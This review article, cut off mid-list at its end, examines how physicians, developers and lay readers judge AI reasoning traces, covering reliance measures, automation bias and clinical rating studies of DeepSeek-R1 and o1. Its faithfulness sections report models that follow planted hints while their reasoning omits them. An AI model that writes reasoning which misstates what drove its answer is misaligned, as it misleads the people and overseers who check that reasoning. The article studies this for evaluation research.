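# How physicians, mathematicians and software developers judge the reasoning of AI models

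## Reasoning traces, expert ratings and measures of trust

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out extended working before it answers. OpenAI released an early version of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Most leading models now work this way. A physician who asks for a diagnosis, or a programmer who asks for help finding a bug, can often read some version of the working beside the answer.

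Reading a model's reasoning might help a person catch a wrong answer, or it might make the wrong answer more convincing. Researchers have studied both possibilities with domain experts, who are trained in the question's field, and with lay readers, who are usually recruited online. The studies are hard to compare because they use "reasoning" for different kinds of text, and because "trust" can mean a questionnaire score in one study and a decision about a patient in another.

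### How a model comes to write a trace

The working itself, exactly as the model wrote it, is the reasoning trace. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which DeepSeek described its model of that name, explains the training in detail. The researchers took an ordinary language model and gave it a template: reasoning between one pair of markers, answer between another. For each question in mathematics, coding or logic the model produced 16 attempts. A program then scored every attempt, with one reward for a correct final answer and one for keeping to the format, and compared it with the other attempts at the same question:

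$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r is an attempt's reward and A is its advantage over the group. Training made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Although nobody graded the reasoning, accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The traces also grew longer, and the model began to recheck earlier steps in them. In one trace, it breaks off an algebra problem with "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again.

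This first version, R1-Zero, wrote traces that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek added sample traces in a conversational style and a reward for staying in one language, and accepted a slight loss of performance. R1's traces are therefore readable and sound somewhat human partly because DeepSeek trained the model to write that way. The training rewarded sound reasoning only to the extent that it contributed to a right answer.

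### Four kinds of text

In an invented question, a 70-year-old man takes lisinopril and spironolactone, two drugs that can raise potassium. His blood potassium is dangerously high at 6.8 mmol/L, and his ECG shows the tall, peaked waves typical of high potassium. Which drug should he get first? The answer is intravenous calcium, which protects the heart within minutes but does not lower his potassium. Four different readers might see the following.

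| Kind of text | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | Potassium 6.8, high. Haemolysed sample? ECG is abnormal, so treat it as real. Insulin with glucose moves potassium into cells. Wait, the question is which comes first. Insulin is too slow for that. Calcium doesn't lower potassium but it steadies the heart now. Calcium. |
| Trace summary | Choosing the first treatment: I compared insulin with calcium and settled on calcium because of the ECG. |
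| Prompted explanation | 1. The ECG shows that potassium is affecting the heart. 2. Calcium steadies the heart within minutes. 3. Insulin acts more slowly. The first drug is therefore calcium. |
| Finished solution | Intravenous calcium gluconate now, then insulin with glucose. Stop lisinopril and spironolactone. Repeat the ECG and the potassium. |

Only the trace contains the doubt about the sample. Red cells that burst in the tube release potassium and give a falsely high reading. If the model had wrongly dismissed that doubt, a reader of the trace could have objected, while a reader of the other three texts would not have known about it. But a trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the word fragments in which models write, and much of it may be dead ends.

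A prompted explanation is the part of an answer that a model writes because someone asked for steps. Models without reasoning training can write one too, and the practice goes back to prompts such as "Let's think step by step". It most resembles what a colleague would offer if asked to justify a decision. A finished solution is what the user wanted, such as a treatment plan, a proof or a program. It may contain a full argument, as a proof does, or almost none.

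How much of a model's reasoning a person can see depends on the company. OpenAI hides its models' raw reasoning tokens from developers and offers an optional summary. Its sample summary for a question about the capital of France has four sentences, mostly about keeping the reply brief and perhaps adding some charm. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for developers, says that a different model writes the summary, that no setting returns the raw text, and that the newest Claude models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. Google also returns summaries of what it calls the raw thoughts of its Gemini models. DeepSeek returns the chain of thought itself in a separate field next to the answer, according to its *Thinking Mode* documentation.

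In *What Is Reasoning*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) points out that this hidden text is technically no different from the model's other text. The model writes ordinary words into a separate channel, and software controls whether they are displayed. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, therefore show everything. Policies also change between versions. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return a summary. When OpenAI launched o1, it explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) why it hid the chain of thought. It wanted to monitor an unaltered chain, so it could not train the chain to follow its policies, and it did not want to show users a chain without that training. It also cited competitive advantage.

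Outside researchers who report on the "reasoning" of an o-series model have therefore worked from a summary, a prompted explanation or a finished solution. The restriction also complicates experiments that compare traces with summaries. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had to use GPT-5 for the summaries and a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full traces. They chose questions on which both models scored the same, but the summaries and traces still differed in style as well as length.

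### Rating the reasoning and deciding with it

In a rating study, experts score the quality of a piece of reasoning but don't use it to make a decision. A panel of physicians might give the potassium trace four out of five for accuracy. Such scores can show which model's reasoning experts prefer and what faults they find in it. They are evidence of how well experts detect errors only if some of the reasoning was wrong and the researchers knew which. When nearly all of the texts are correct, experts could give high ratings whether they checked carefully or not at all. Raters are also asked to look for faults and have time to do it, so they will probably notice more than the same physicians would on a ward.

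In a reliance study, people answer questions with the model's output in view, and researchers count how often they follow or reject it. This comes closer to measuring the harm that matters, but it doesn't reveal the reason for each decision. A cardiologist who rejects a wrong recommendation may have found the faulty step, or may have already known the answer and skipped the reasoning. Researchers can narrow down the reason by planting a mistake at a known place (a seeded error) and asking participants to point to it.

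Few studies of medical models assess both the quality of the models' outputs and whether the models improve clinical decisions. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) describes these as separate lines of research with little contact between them. The research that produced the measures of reliance has also involved few experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. The participants in 20 of them were novices, mostly crowd workers, and about half of the papers listed this as a limitation.

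### What people say and what they do

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale. Reliance is behaviour, and it doesn't always match trust. A person may distrust a bank adviser but follow the advice because it seems the best on offer, or trust the adviser but turn down a particular suggestion.

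In experiments, people's reported trust in an AI does not always match how they use its advice or how well they perform. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), stated reliance on the AI correlated with following its advice at r = .425, which leaves more than 80% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Reported reliance tended to be higher among people who used the AI's explanations in their decisions and lower among those who used the underlying evidence. When Schemmer and colleagues added explanations to an AI's advice, participants took up correct advice more often, but their average trust rating barely changed (4.45 without explanations, 4.40 with them). Fernandes and colleagues found that summaries of the reasoning raised trust without changing test scores. A questionnaire result is therefore weak evidence about whether anyone would catch an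 error, as is an expert's statement that a trace made the model seem more trustworthy.

### Counting reliance

The simplest behavioural measure is adherence, the share of cases in which a person's final answer matches the model's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls this the agreement fraction. It also defines a switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the model's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right. Final accuracy does, but it doesn't separate cases in which the advice corrected a person's error from those in which it caused one.

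Researchers want to measure appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer and colleagues borrowed a design from older psychological research on human advisers, in which the participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then answers again. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether a physician who ends up wrong was misled by the advice or would have been wrong anyway.

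First answer, advice and final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues drop the four in which the first answer and the advice agree, because a person who already holds the model's answer reveals nothing by keeping it. Two proportions describe the rest. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of a person's wrong answers that right advice corrected:

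$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer wrong, advice right}}$$

Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right answers that the person kept against wrong advice:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer right, advice wrong}}$$

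Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect reader would score 1 on both.

An invented example shows why one number is not enough. A physician answers 100 questions alone and gets 60 right. The model gets 80 of them right: 50 of the 60 the physician got right and 30 of the 40 the physician got wrong. On the other 10 questions the physician got wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer, so the physician keeps it. Suppose the physician answers the questions once with only the model's answers and once, with no memory of the earlier attempt, with both the answers and the reasoning.

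| | Answer only | Answer with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected by right advice | 12 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| RAIR | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| RSR | 80% | 40% |
| Right answers abandoned | 2 | 6 |
| Final accuracy | 70% | 78% |

Accuracy rises from 60% for the physician alone to 70% and then to 78%, and a paper that reported only accuracy would recommend showing the reasoning. But the number of patients whose correct diagnosis the physician abandoned also triples. Accuracy still rises because the model is right three times as often as the physician when they disagree. Chanda and colleagues found the same pattern among real physicians, whose average accuracy rose even though 23 initially correct answers became wrong.

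Both proportions have a drawback when used to compare experts with lay readers, because the two groups' denominators contain different questions. An expert's wrong first answers are mostly on hard cases, where the reasoning is also hard to check, while a lay reader's include many easy ones. When a good physician consults a good model, RSR also tends to be based on few decisions, because cases in which the physician is right and the model wrong are rare (48 out of 736 in the study by Chanda and colleagues).

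### Telling right advice from wrong

In the invented example it is tempting to conclude that the reasoning made the physician a worse judge of wrong advice. It made the physician readier to accept advice of any kind. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), separates the two. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out a signal from noise:

$$d' = z(\text{rate of accepting right advice}) - z(\text{rate of accepting wrong advice})$$

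The function z converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve: z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(20%) is about −0.84. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of 0, whether they accept nearly all of it or almost none.

In cases of disagreement, RAIR is the rate of accepting right advice, and 1 − RSR is the rate of accepting wrong advice. When the physician in the example sees only the answer, d′ = z(40%) − z(20%) = −0.25 + 0.84 = 0.59. When the physician also sees the reasoning, d′ = z(80%) − z(60%) = 0.84 − 0.25 = 0.59. The reasoning makes the physician more likely to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

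The same arithmetic changes the interpretation of an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, in which 199 crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a classifier. Without explanations, RAIR was 29.6% and RSR was 71.9%, and the researchers took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants accepted right advice in 29.6% of cases and wrong advice in 28.1%, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. The high RSR therefore reflected a reluctance to take any advice more than an ability to tell right advice from wrong. When the words that had influenced the classifier were highlighted, RAIR rose to 38.9% and RSR changed little, at 69.5%. This raised d′ to about 0.23, which is still low. Both d′ values are rough because they are calculated from group averages.

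*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) gives a clearer example of people becoming more willing to accept AI advice without getting better at judging whether it is right. Adding written explanations to the advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the paper reports no measurable difference between the explanations' effect on adherence to correct advice and their effect on adherence to incorrect advice, and it warns against taking the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell the two apart. Accepting more advice, regardless of whether it is correct, raises the share of appropriate decisions whenever the model is right more than half the time.

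d′ can also mislead when a study collects no first answers. Researchers can still compute it over all the advice, but the result then includes whatever the participants knew beforehand, so an expert would appear highly sensitive even without reading the reasoning.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Chanda and colleagues note that it would appear as a high RAIR with an RSR close to zero, because the person accepts good and bad advice alike. The pattern alone does not establish the cause. A physician who abandons a right answer after reading a wrong argument closely and testing each step produces the same result as one who clicked "accept" after two seconds. Slowing people down might help the physician who clicked quickly, but not the one who read closely. Reading times, recordings of people thinking aloud and deliberately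 planted errors all help to distinguish the two cases. A study with none of these can measure over-reliance but cannot show its cause.

### Faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. It is separate from whether the reasoning is right and whether readers can tell. Researchers have caught models writing reasoning that does not reflect how they reached their answers. OpenAI praised o1's hidden chain of thought as a way to monitor the model, "assuming it is faithful and legible".

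An unfaithful trace can still contain a valid argument. Suppose the potassium question had included a colleague's remark, "I'd go for calcium", which led the model to choose calcium. The trace doesn't mention the remark but gives the correct pharmacology. A physician who checks the steps will find them correct and have good grounds for giving calcium, even though the steps played no part in producing the answer. The danger is that if the colleague had written "insulin", the model might have argued just as fluently for insulin.

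A trace can also be a faithful record of a bad argument that reaches the right answer. Suppose calcium was the right drug, but the model chose it because of a false association between calcium and falling potassium levels. A trace containing the line "calcium lowers potassium fastest, so calcium" would then accurately report the model's faulty reasoning.

Experts can judge an argument by reading it, but testing whether it reflects how the model reached its answer takes an experiment, such as deleting a colleague's remark from the prompt and seeing whether the answer changes. A physician cannot tell from the text alone that the remark led to the answer, so expertise can protect a reader against unfaithful reasoning only when the reasoning is also wrong. Summaries add a further gap because they may differ from the trace as well as from the process behind it, and a reader who has only the summary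 cannot check for either difference.

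## Three views on whether expertise protects a reader

Researchers disagree about what a domain expert gains from reading a model's reasoning. On the inspection view, the expert finds the faulty step in a wrong argument. On the persuasion view, a fluent wrong argument convinces experts as well as lay readers. On the outside-check view, testing the answer against something other than the model's text protects the reader, so careful reading matters less. Few authors hold only one of these views. *Interacting with AI Reasoning Models* (Treude and Kula, 2025), a research agenda for software engineering, offers arguments for all three.

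### Inspection: finding the step that fails

The inspection view responds to the complaint that earlier AI systems gave answers without reasons. Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, call visible reasoning a solution to this "black box problem", because someone who follows DeepSeek-R1's trace can see which knowledge gap or reasoning error led to a wrong answer. Treude and Kula expect the same benefit for developers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, explain that expertise helps because a physician can compare each step with what they know about the field.

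Expertise can protect a reader only if a wrong answer leaves a visible fault in the text. For example, Treude and Kula asked a Google reasoning model to make a function produce a PDF report, and it recommended PyFPDF, a simple software library. Its reasoning showed that it had assumed the report would be basic, so a developer who needs embedded images can see that assumption and choose another library.

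Faults of omission are harder to see, though. In a second example, the researchers asked two models whether some C code had security vulnerabilities. A number in the code can overflow, meaning it passes its maximum and wraps around, which can keep a loop running forever and give attackers something to exploit. OpenAI's o1 flagged this as a security risk. The Google model also identified the overflow, but treated it as an ordinary bug and found no obvious vulnerability. Treude and Kula reply that the reasoning at least shows that the model focused on general bugs, which a developer who read only the answer would miss. But to notice the omission, a developer has to know that attackers can exploit overflows.

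The view also depends on experts recognising a fault when they see one. Recognising a mistake is often easier than producing the right answer unaided, so an expert who can do it may not already know the answer and may still gain from reading the reasoning. When R1 recommended surgery for a blocked leg artery and skipped the blood thinner that should come first, a clinician could spot the missing step without having planned the whole treatment. However, the clinician who examined R1's errors for Moëll and colleagues already knew which answers were wrong.

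Finally, the expert has to act on the fault and reject the answer. Spitzer and colleagues raise the objection that automation bias may prevent this, since models write explanations that sound convincing but contain errors. They answer with a randomised trial in which radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations diagnosed more accurately than those who saw only a diagnosis. The radiologists read explanations that GPT-4 was prompted to write, so the trial supports the inspection view for that kind of text but is weaker evidence about raw traces.

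### Persuasion: fluent reasoning convinces experts too

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model's reasoning could lead an expert to defer to it. Text in which an option is considered, doubted and revised resembles a person thinking, which makes the model seem capable of judgement. This alone doesn't produce deference, because most people can think but few should be trusted to calculate a drug dose. Readers defer when they also believe that the model is more accurate or better informed than they are. The model's conclusion then replaces their own weighing of the evidence, when it should only add to it. In an earlier study the paper cites, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

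The view assumes that readers take fluency and length as signs of quality. Experts could perhaps learn to treat length as a sign of error instead. Moëll and colleagues found that R1's longer traces were more often wrong, and they suggest displaying the length to clinicians as a warning. That suggestion rests on seven wrong answers from one model, and it helps only readers who know about it. There is also little evidence for the assumption. Lack and colleagues present an argument but no experiment of their own, and they describe the evidence on deference outside medicine as largely anecdotal.

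The claim that checking takes time is easier to accept. Treude and Kula have hopes for visible reasoning, but they write that engineers rarely have the time or "cognitive bandwidth" to verify every thought. They propose software that condenses the trace and highlights its main assumptions. This would help if the software kept the steps that matter, which the summary in the potassium case did not, but they list how to identify those steps as an open research question.

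Expertise is also narrow. A radiologist who specialises in the abdomen knows less about brain scans and may have to rely on the model's reputation. Lack and colleagues warn that clinicians may assume a model that detects pneumonia well is a good diagnostician in general, although it may fail on rarer diseases. Spitzer and colleagues, however, found that step-by-step explanations led to better diagnoses than lists of possible diagnoses did, both among general radiologists and among subspecialists working on cases in their own area. But the risk is greatest for subspecialists working outside their area, and neither analysis isolates those cases.

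### Whether the reasoning shows what drove the answer

The persuasion view's last premise is that a trace may be unfaithful, so an expert can check every step and still not learn why the model gave its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers overlook this. They had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, most of them from 2024 and 2025. It found that 21.7% of the papers had a method or safety argument that depended on the written reasoning being a true account of the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did.

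Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that favours a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful trace should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and R1 did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful traces tended to be longer than the faithful ones.

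Young then tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times, and their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A second method of classifying the traces gave an overall rate of 82.6%, and nobody hand-labelled a sample to check which method was more accurate.

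The differences between hints are more informative than the overall rate. Models acknowledged a supposedly leaked answer key in 79.4% of cases, but a Stanford professor's opinion in only 53.9%. The professor's opinion resembles the colleague's "I'd go for calcium" in the potassium case, and such remarks are common on hospital wards.

Someone who reads only the answer will usually miss an influence that the trace would have revealed. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers that followed did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Unfaithfulness is therefore a stronger objection to relying on finished answers than to relying on raw traces.

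Training seems to help as well. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention such cues much more often than ordinary models. Barez and colleagues quote the paper's rates as 59% for R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which has no comparable reasoning training.

Another test changes the reasoning but not the question. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer from a Canadian AI institute, describes experiments in which researchers cut off part of a model's reasoning, or inserted a mistake, and then let the model finish. Accuracy fell sharply on hard benchmarks but barely changed on easy ones, even when the researchers removed all the reasoning. This mildly supports the inspection view, because an expert is most likely to need the reasoning on a hard question. Barez and colleagues accept that models may need written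 steps for complex problems and conclude that researchers should judge faithfulness task by task.

#### Tests on medical questions

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. The researchers asked for step-by-step explanations, then blanked out the parts of the question that matched the steps, one at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer. When the researchers added a hint that a wrong option was correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

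Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, used a similar design with six models, including a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, and 150 exam questions. Each model wrote out its reasoning and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers deleted each concept from the question in turn, asked again, and calculated a score:

$$\text{causal faithfulness} = \frac{\text{cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer}}{\text{all cited concepts}}$$

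One question described a newborn with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini cited both the facial features and the heart defect. Removing the facial features from the question did not change its answer, but removing the heart defect did, so only the heart defect counted as a real reason. Across all models and questions, 23.3% of cited concepts counted as real reasons. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign that models often reach right answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards.

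One of at least two other explanations is redundancy. In the potassium case, the blood result and the ECG both point to calcium, so a model that used both might still choose calcium if either were removed. The test would then count both as unused. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes this objection to the test by Afolabi and colleagues, and Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to their own. Correct answers probably have more evidence behind them on average, so redundancy would lower their scores.

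The other explanation is noise, since a model whose answers to the same question vary will also tend to change its answer after a deletion, whether or not it used the deleted concept. Bolla and colleagues found that models scored higher on questions they answered less consistently (a correlation of −0.466 between consistency and score). The researchers read this as evidence that consistent answers can hide shortcuts, but random variation would produce the same pattern. The 23.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the models used the reasons they gave.

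In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured faithfulness by mapping which earlier steps in a trace logically support each later one, then estimating how much the model's predictions depended on the rest of the trace. They did not delete anything from the question. Models were less certain of their answers when this dependence was high. But the dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was correct, so an unfaithful trace is weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

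#### Whether faithfulness matters to the reader

The best objection to the faithfulness premise is that an unfaithful trace can still give a doctor good grounds for a decision, as in the potassium case. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness from verifiability, meaning whether someone can check a trace step by step. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise separates validity from faithfulness.

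Barez and colleagues accept that a textbook justification can help a doctor verify a diagnosis that the model copied from a similar case, but reply that such explanations may encourage too much trust and hide systematic errors. The two positions concern different decisions. A valid argument is enough for the current patient, but to decide whether to rely on the model for the next one, the doctor needs to know what determined its answers. A plausible argument can mislead even a careful reader about that.

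### Outside checks: testing the answer another way

The main argument for the outside-check view, which Lack and colleagues take from the ethicist Alex John London, compares AI tools to drugs. Doctors often prescribe a drug without knowing exactly how it works, because good trials have shown that it helps a particular group of patients. On this view, clinical studies should justify using an AI tool in the same way, and the tool's explanations can't replace those studies.

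A trial measures how a tool performs across many patients, but a physician has to decide about one. A model that is right 90% of the time may be wrong about that patient. Lack and colleagues answer that clinicians should ideally know in which kinds of cases a tool is more likely to fail, and that researchers can find this out by measuring its performance. This reduces the problem, but studies will include few patients with unusual combinations of diseases, and physicians may most want a second opinion about those patients.

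Individual claims can also be tested. The survey *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that systems tie critical claims to clinical guidelines or other authoritative sources, mark steps that lack support, and decline to answer when evidence is insufficient. For software, Treude and Kula suggest static analysis, which examines code without running it, and formal verification, which proves that code meets a specification.

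Such checks cover only what someone thought to check. Tests of the PDF function could all pass while the report still lacked the images its users needed, because nobody had written that requirement down. Reading the trace would have revealed the assumption. Treude and Kula therefore propose combining checks with reading. Software would extract assumptions from the reasoning, and developers would confirm or challenge them, with outside tools where possible. The proposal is sensible, but it weakens the claim that reading matters less, since someone or something still has to find the right assumption in the text.

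Lack and colleagues go further and would discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They argue that even a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may not lead the user to reject the answer. The potassium case suggests a drawback to this advice. The trace raised the doubt about burst red cells, though a second blood sample would settle it far better than rereading the trace.

### Where the views disagree

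The views lead to different expectations on five questions that experiments can address.

| Question | Inspection | Persuasion | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do experts' ratings of reasoning track whether the answer is right? | Yes, because experts notice the faulty steps | Weakly, because fluent errors also score well | Mainly when raters can check the answer independently |
| Do experts reject wrong advice when they see the reasoning? | More often than when they see only the answer | Less often, because reasoning makes all advice more convincing | Only if they have some way to test it |
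| Does experience help? | Yes, it helps readers find errors | Only within the reader's own specialty | Less than a good test does |
| Do experts read the trace? | They must, or it can't protect them | Often they skim it | It matters little if they test the answer |
| Do experts differ from lay readers? | Considerably | Less than experts expect | Mostly in knowing which tests to run |

The second question separates the views most clearly. If seeing the reasoning helps experts check the advice, their sensitivity (d′), meaning their ability to tell correct advice from incorrect, should rise. If the reasoning only persuades them, they should accept more of both correct and incorrect advice, while d′ stays flat or falls.

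Lack and colleagues cite experiments on skin diagnosis in which lay participants showed more automation bias when they saw explanations, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. The physicians may have found the errors in the explanations, as the inspection view predicts. Or they may have recognised the condition from the picture and paid little attention to the explanation.

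## Physicians' ratings of clinical reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and o-series models

If experts can find the faulty step in a wrong argument, physicians should rate reasoning lower when it leads to a wrong answer. Researchers had many chances to test this after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, found 353 original articles on medical uses of DeepSeek's models from the next ten months. They classed two thirds as low-quality evidence and 6.8% as high-quality. Studies in which physicians assessed a model's reasoning as well as its answers typically had one to three raters, who often knew the correct answer.

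### R1 compared with o1

*Comparative benchmarking of the DeepSeek large language model on medical tasks* (Tordjman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared R1 with o1 and with Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has no reasoning training. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, o1 got 95% right, R1 92% and Llama 83%. On written cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, R1 and o1 scored about the same, at 57% and 55%. But raters gave R1's diagnostic reasoning steps an average score of 3.61, compared with 3.22 for o1's and 3.13 for Llama's. A digest of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 Shows Promise—and Limits—in Medical AI Benchmarking* (2025), describes the raters as clinicians.

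Llama's reasoning scored only slightly worse than o1's, although Llama got more than three times as many exam questions wrong. The exam and the reasoning scores come from different tasks, which makes the mismatch hard to interpret. Li, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Punching Above Its Weight*, had physicians score both the answers and the reasoning on the same questions. They put 20 questions about pancreatic cancer to R1 and o1 through the companies' websites, and took the correct answers from US treatment guidelines. Two pancreatic surgeons scored the answers. Two other physicians, who had experience with generative AI, scored the reasoning on five-point scales without seeing the questions or the answers. None of the raters knew which model had written what.

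| | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the answer (median) | 5 | 5 |
| Completely correct answers | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Comprehensiveness of the answer (median) | 5 | 4.5 |
| Length of the answer (median) | 544 characters | 248 characters |
| Logical coherence of the reasoning (median) | 5 | 4 |
| Error handling in the reasoning (median) | 5 | 4 |
| Full marks on both reasoning scales | 15 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

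The design avoids the common problem that raters who know an answer is wrong can look for faults in the reasoning. It also allows a rough test of whether high marks for reasoning go with correct answers. o1 gave 14 completely correct answers but earned full marks for its reasoning only once, so at least 13 of its correct answers came with reasoning that lost marks. R1 earned full marks for its reasoning on 15 questions but answered only 14 completely correctly, so the physicians gave full marks to the reasoning behind at least one answer that was not completely correct.

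Both models wrongly said that the drug adagrasib is not indicated for pancreatic cancer with a KRAS G12C mutation, although the guidelines have recommended it as a later treatment since March 2023. An argument from that outdated premise can be coherent, so only someone who knows the guideline or looks it up will reject it, as the outside-check view would predict.

The two physicians who scored the reasoning also agreed with each other less than the surgeons did. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.624, compared with 0.813 for the surgeons. A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they agree perfectly.

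### A visible trace against a hidden one

R1's lead probably has a lot to do with the raters reading its actual reasoning trace, while for o1 they read a summary written by a second model, because OpenAI hides the original. Li and colleagues name this as one possible reason for o1's lower scores. Error handling is especially hard to judge from a summary. If o1 noticed a mistake and went back, but the summary included only the corrected version, the raters could not credit o1 for the correction.

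This would also explain how o1 got 14 answers right with reasoning that physicians marked down, since they were marking summaries rather than the reasoning that produced the answers. Li and colleagues suggest that o1 may also rely on hidden, non-linear reasoning that no readable chain of thought would capture. That may be true, but the summaries are enough to explain the result.

Differences in length and style may also have weakened the blinding. R1's traces are long and conversational, while o1's summaries are short and tidy. Li and colleagues had chosen raters who knew the technology, and a physician who had used both websites could probably guess which text came from which model.

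Weak evidence suggests that R1's advantage doesn't depend entirely on its visible trace. In *Open-source versus proprietary large language models for academic writing in medicine*, raters scored finished essays and answers about neuroradiology, and R1 averaged 3.23 to o1's 3.02. One of R1's clearest leads was in "reasoning depth", but none of the differences on the 14 criteria remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The results suggest that raters may simply like the way R1 writes.

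Length is harder to separate from quality. Li and colleagues asked both models to be brief, but R1's answers were still about twice as long as the other model's. The surgeons found them more comprehensive but no more accurate. The higher rating for comprehensiveness is reasonable, because a longer answer has room to cover more. Length becomes a problem if it also raises the marks for reasoning, which Li and colleagues can't rule out because they did not compare answers of equal length.

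R1 has not kept its lead in comparisons with newer models. In *Intelligence without intuition*, a pilot study on physiotherapy for low back pain, R1, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all had median reasoning scores of 8 ("competent") or 9 ("proficient"), with no significant difference between them. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, three senior orthopaedic specialists scored the models' rationales without knowing which model had written each one. For understanding and reasoning, they gave ChatGPT 5.1 an average of 4.55 out of 5 and DeepSeek V3.2 an average of 4.14. For trust and satisfaction, DeepSeek scored slightly higher, at 3.96 compared with 3.88 for ChatGPT.

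OpenAI replaced o1 with o3 and then with the GPT-5 series, and has since released newer models. DeepSeek followed R1 with V3.2, and Google has replaced the Gemini versions used in these studies. The 2025 scores are therefore out of date as a ranking, but they are still useful evidence of how physicians judge reasoning, which changes more slowly.

### Explaining errors with the answer key at hand

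Moëll and colleagues gave R1 100 randomly chosen questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and it answered 93 correctly according to the answer key. They then broke the reasoning behind the seven wrong answers into separate decisions. A single clinician, a co-author who knew these answers were wrong, compared those decisions with good medical practice.

One question concerned a 68-year-old man with leg pain and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. R1's reasoning went roughly as follows:

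1. The leg has suddenly lost its blood supply (acute limb ischaemia). This is correct.
2. A clot probably travelled there from the heart, given the atrial fibrillation. This is also correct.
3. The leg is in immediate danger, according to the Rutherford classification, which grades how badly a limb is threatened. The clinician counted this as a strength.
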